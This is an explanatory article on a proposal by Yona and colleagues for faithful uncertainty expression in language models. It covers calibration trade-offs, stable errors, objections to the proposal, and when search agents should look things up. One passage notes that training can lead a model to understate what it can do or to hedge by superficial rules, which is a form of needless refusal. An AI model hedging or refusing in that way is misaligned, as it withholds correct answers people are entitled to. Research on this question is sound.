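Under this standard, "I am confident" means that the model would probably repeat the answer, and "I am not sure" means that it might well give a different one. The paper argues that this is achievable because the model has to match its words to its own internal state, which is available to it, and this is easier than matching them to the world.

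Their simulated model, with an AUROC of 0.71, had to withhold 59 of 100 answers to bring its errors down to 5. Under the proposal, it would give those 59 answers with a warning, and the reader would get 39 more correct answers and 20 more wrong ones. That helps a reader who can check the answers a lot, but a reader who can't check them has no way of knowing which third are false. The calculation also assumes that the model's reported confidence is calibrated as well as faithful. A model could faithfully report that it would repeat an answer 60% of the time and be right about such answers only 30% of the time.

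Stable errors are a bigger gap in the proposal. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, a confident statement of that answer counts as faithful. Yona and colleagues call these errors "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge can fix them. Tan and colleagues found that such errors make up a growing share of mistakes in larger models, so faithful hedging would flag a smaller share of their errors. The new definition could also lower a model's hallucination rate without changing the number of false statements it makes.

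Current models express their uncertainty poorly, and usually sound decisive even when repeated attempts produce conflicting answers. Special prompts, further training and direct adjustment of a model's internal activity have each given promising early results. Training is difficult because the correct label depends on which questions the model can already answer. Training a model to reply "I don't know" to a question it can answer teaches it to understate what it can do. A model may also learn a superficial rule, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name. The wording should fit the reason for the doubt. "It depends on what you meant" is right for an ambiguous question but misleading when the model can't recall a date.

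One of the three objections the paper answers is that work on uncertainty would take effort away from making models more knowledgeable. The paper replies that developers have every incentive to keep adding knowledge, and that the two efforts complement each other.

Another objection is that people prefer confident answers. The reply is that the proposal does not apply to creative work, and that in a long text the model can mark a single date or line of code as uncertain without cluttering the rest. This would help readers of a report with thirty claims find the few that most need checking. But the commercial pressure to sound sure when answering factual questions would remain.

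The strongest objection is that models represent truth internally and researchers just need better probes to read it. Yona and colleagues doubt that one such representation covers every obscure fact, though they accept that the search is worthwhile. They point out that usable confidence signals already exist, while a general signal of truth has not been found. Later results partly support both sides. The program that Nguyen and colleagues trained shows that better reading of internal signals can improve decisions, but only for questions that have no answer. Carbon's scores suggest that models can also get better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones on obscure facts. Google has not published its method, however, so the scores don't show whether better use of internal signals was the reason.

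### Knowing when to search

Yona and colleagues argue that a model with a search tool still needs to identify gaps in its knowledge. Search solves what they call the storage problem, since the model no longer has to hold every fact in its parameters. But it creates a control problem, because the system has to determine when to search, when the evidence is sufficient and whether to rely on a page that contradicts the model's memory.

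At present, when a model searches depends largely on the software around it, which follows fixed rules such as searching for certain types of question. Studies have found that search agents look up far more than they need to. A model that could estimate its own uncertainty could skip the search for facts it recalls reliably and keep searching while it is still uncertain. It could also give due weight to a confident, well-founded answer from memory when a retrieved document is wrong. In the ClashEval experiment, models often followed such documents.

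Ordinary benchmarks don't show whether an agent has this ability, because they score only the final answer. An agent that searches for everything and copies what it finds will do well until the search returns poor results. Yona and colleagues would therefore also penalize an agent for searching for facts it already knows, or for accepting a source that conflicts with them, even if its final answer is right.

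Penalizing those habits carries a risk, because a model can be confident in an answer that is out of date. A model whose training data ended in June 2026 could be certain that Keir Starmer was Britain's prime minister and name him every time it was asked. An agent that searched only when it was unsure would not look this up, and it would have reason to distrust a page naming Andy Burnham if it came across one. For such questions, the agent also has to recognize that the answer may have changed since its training, however sure it is of the old one.
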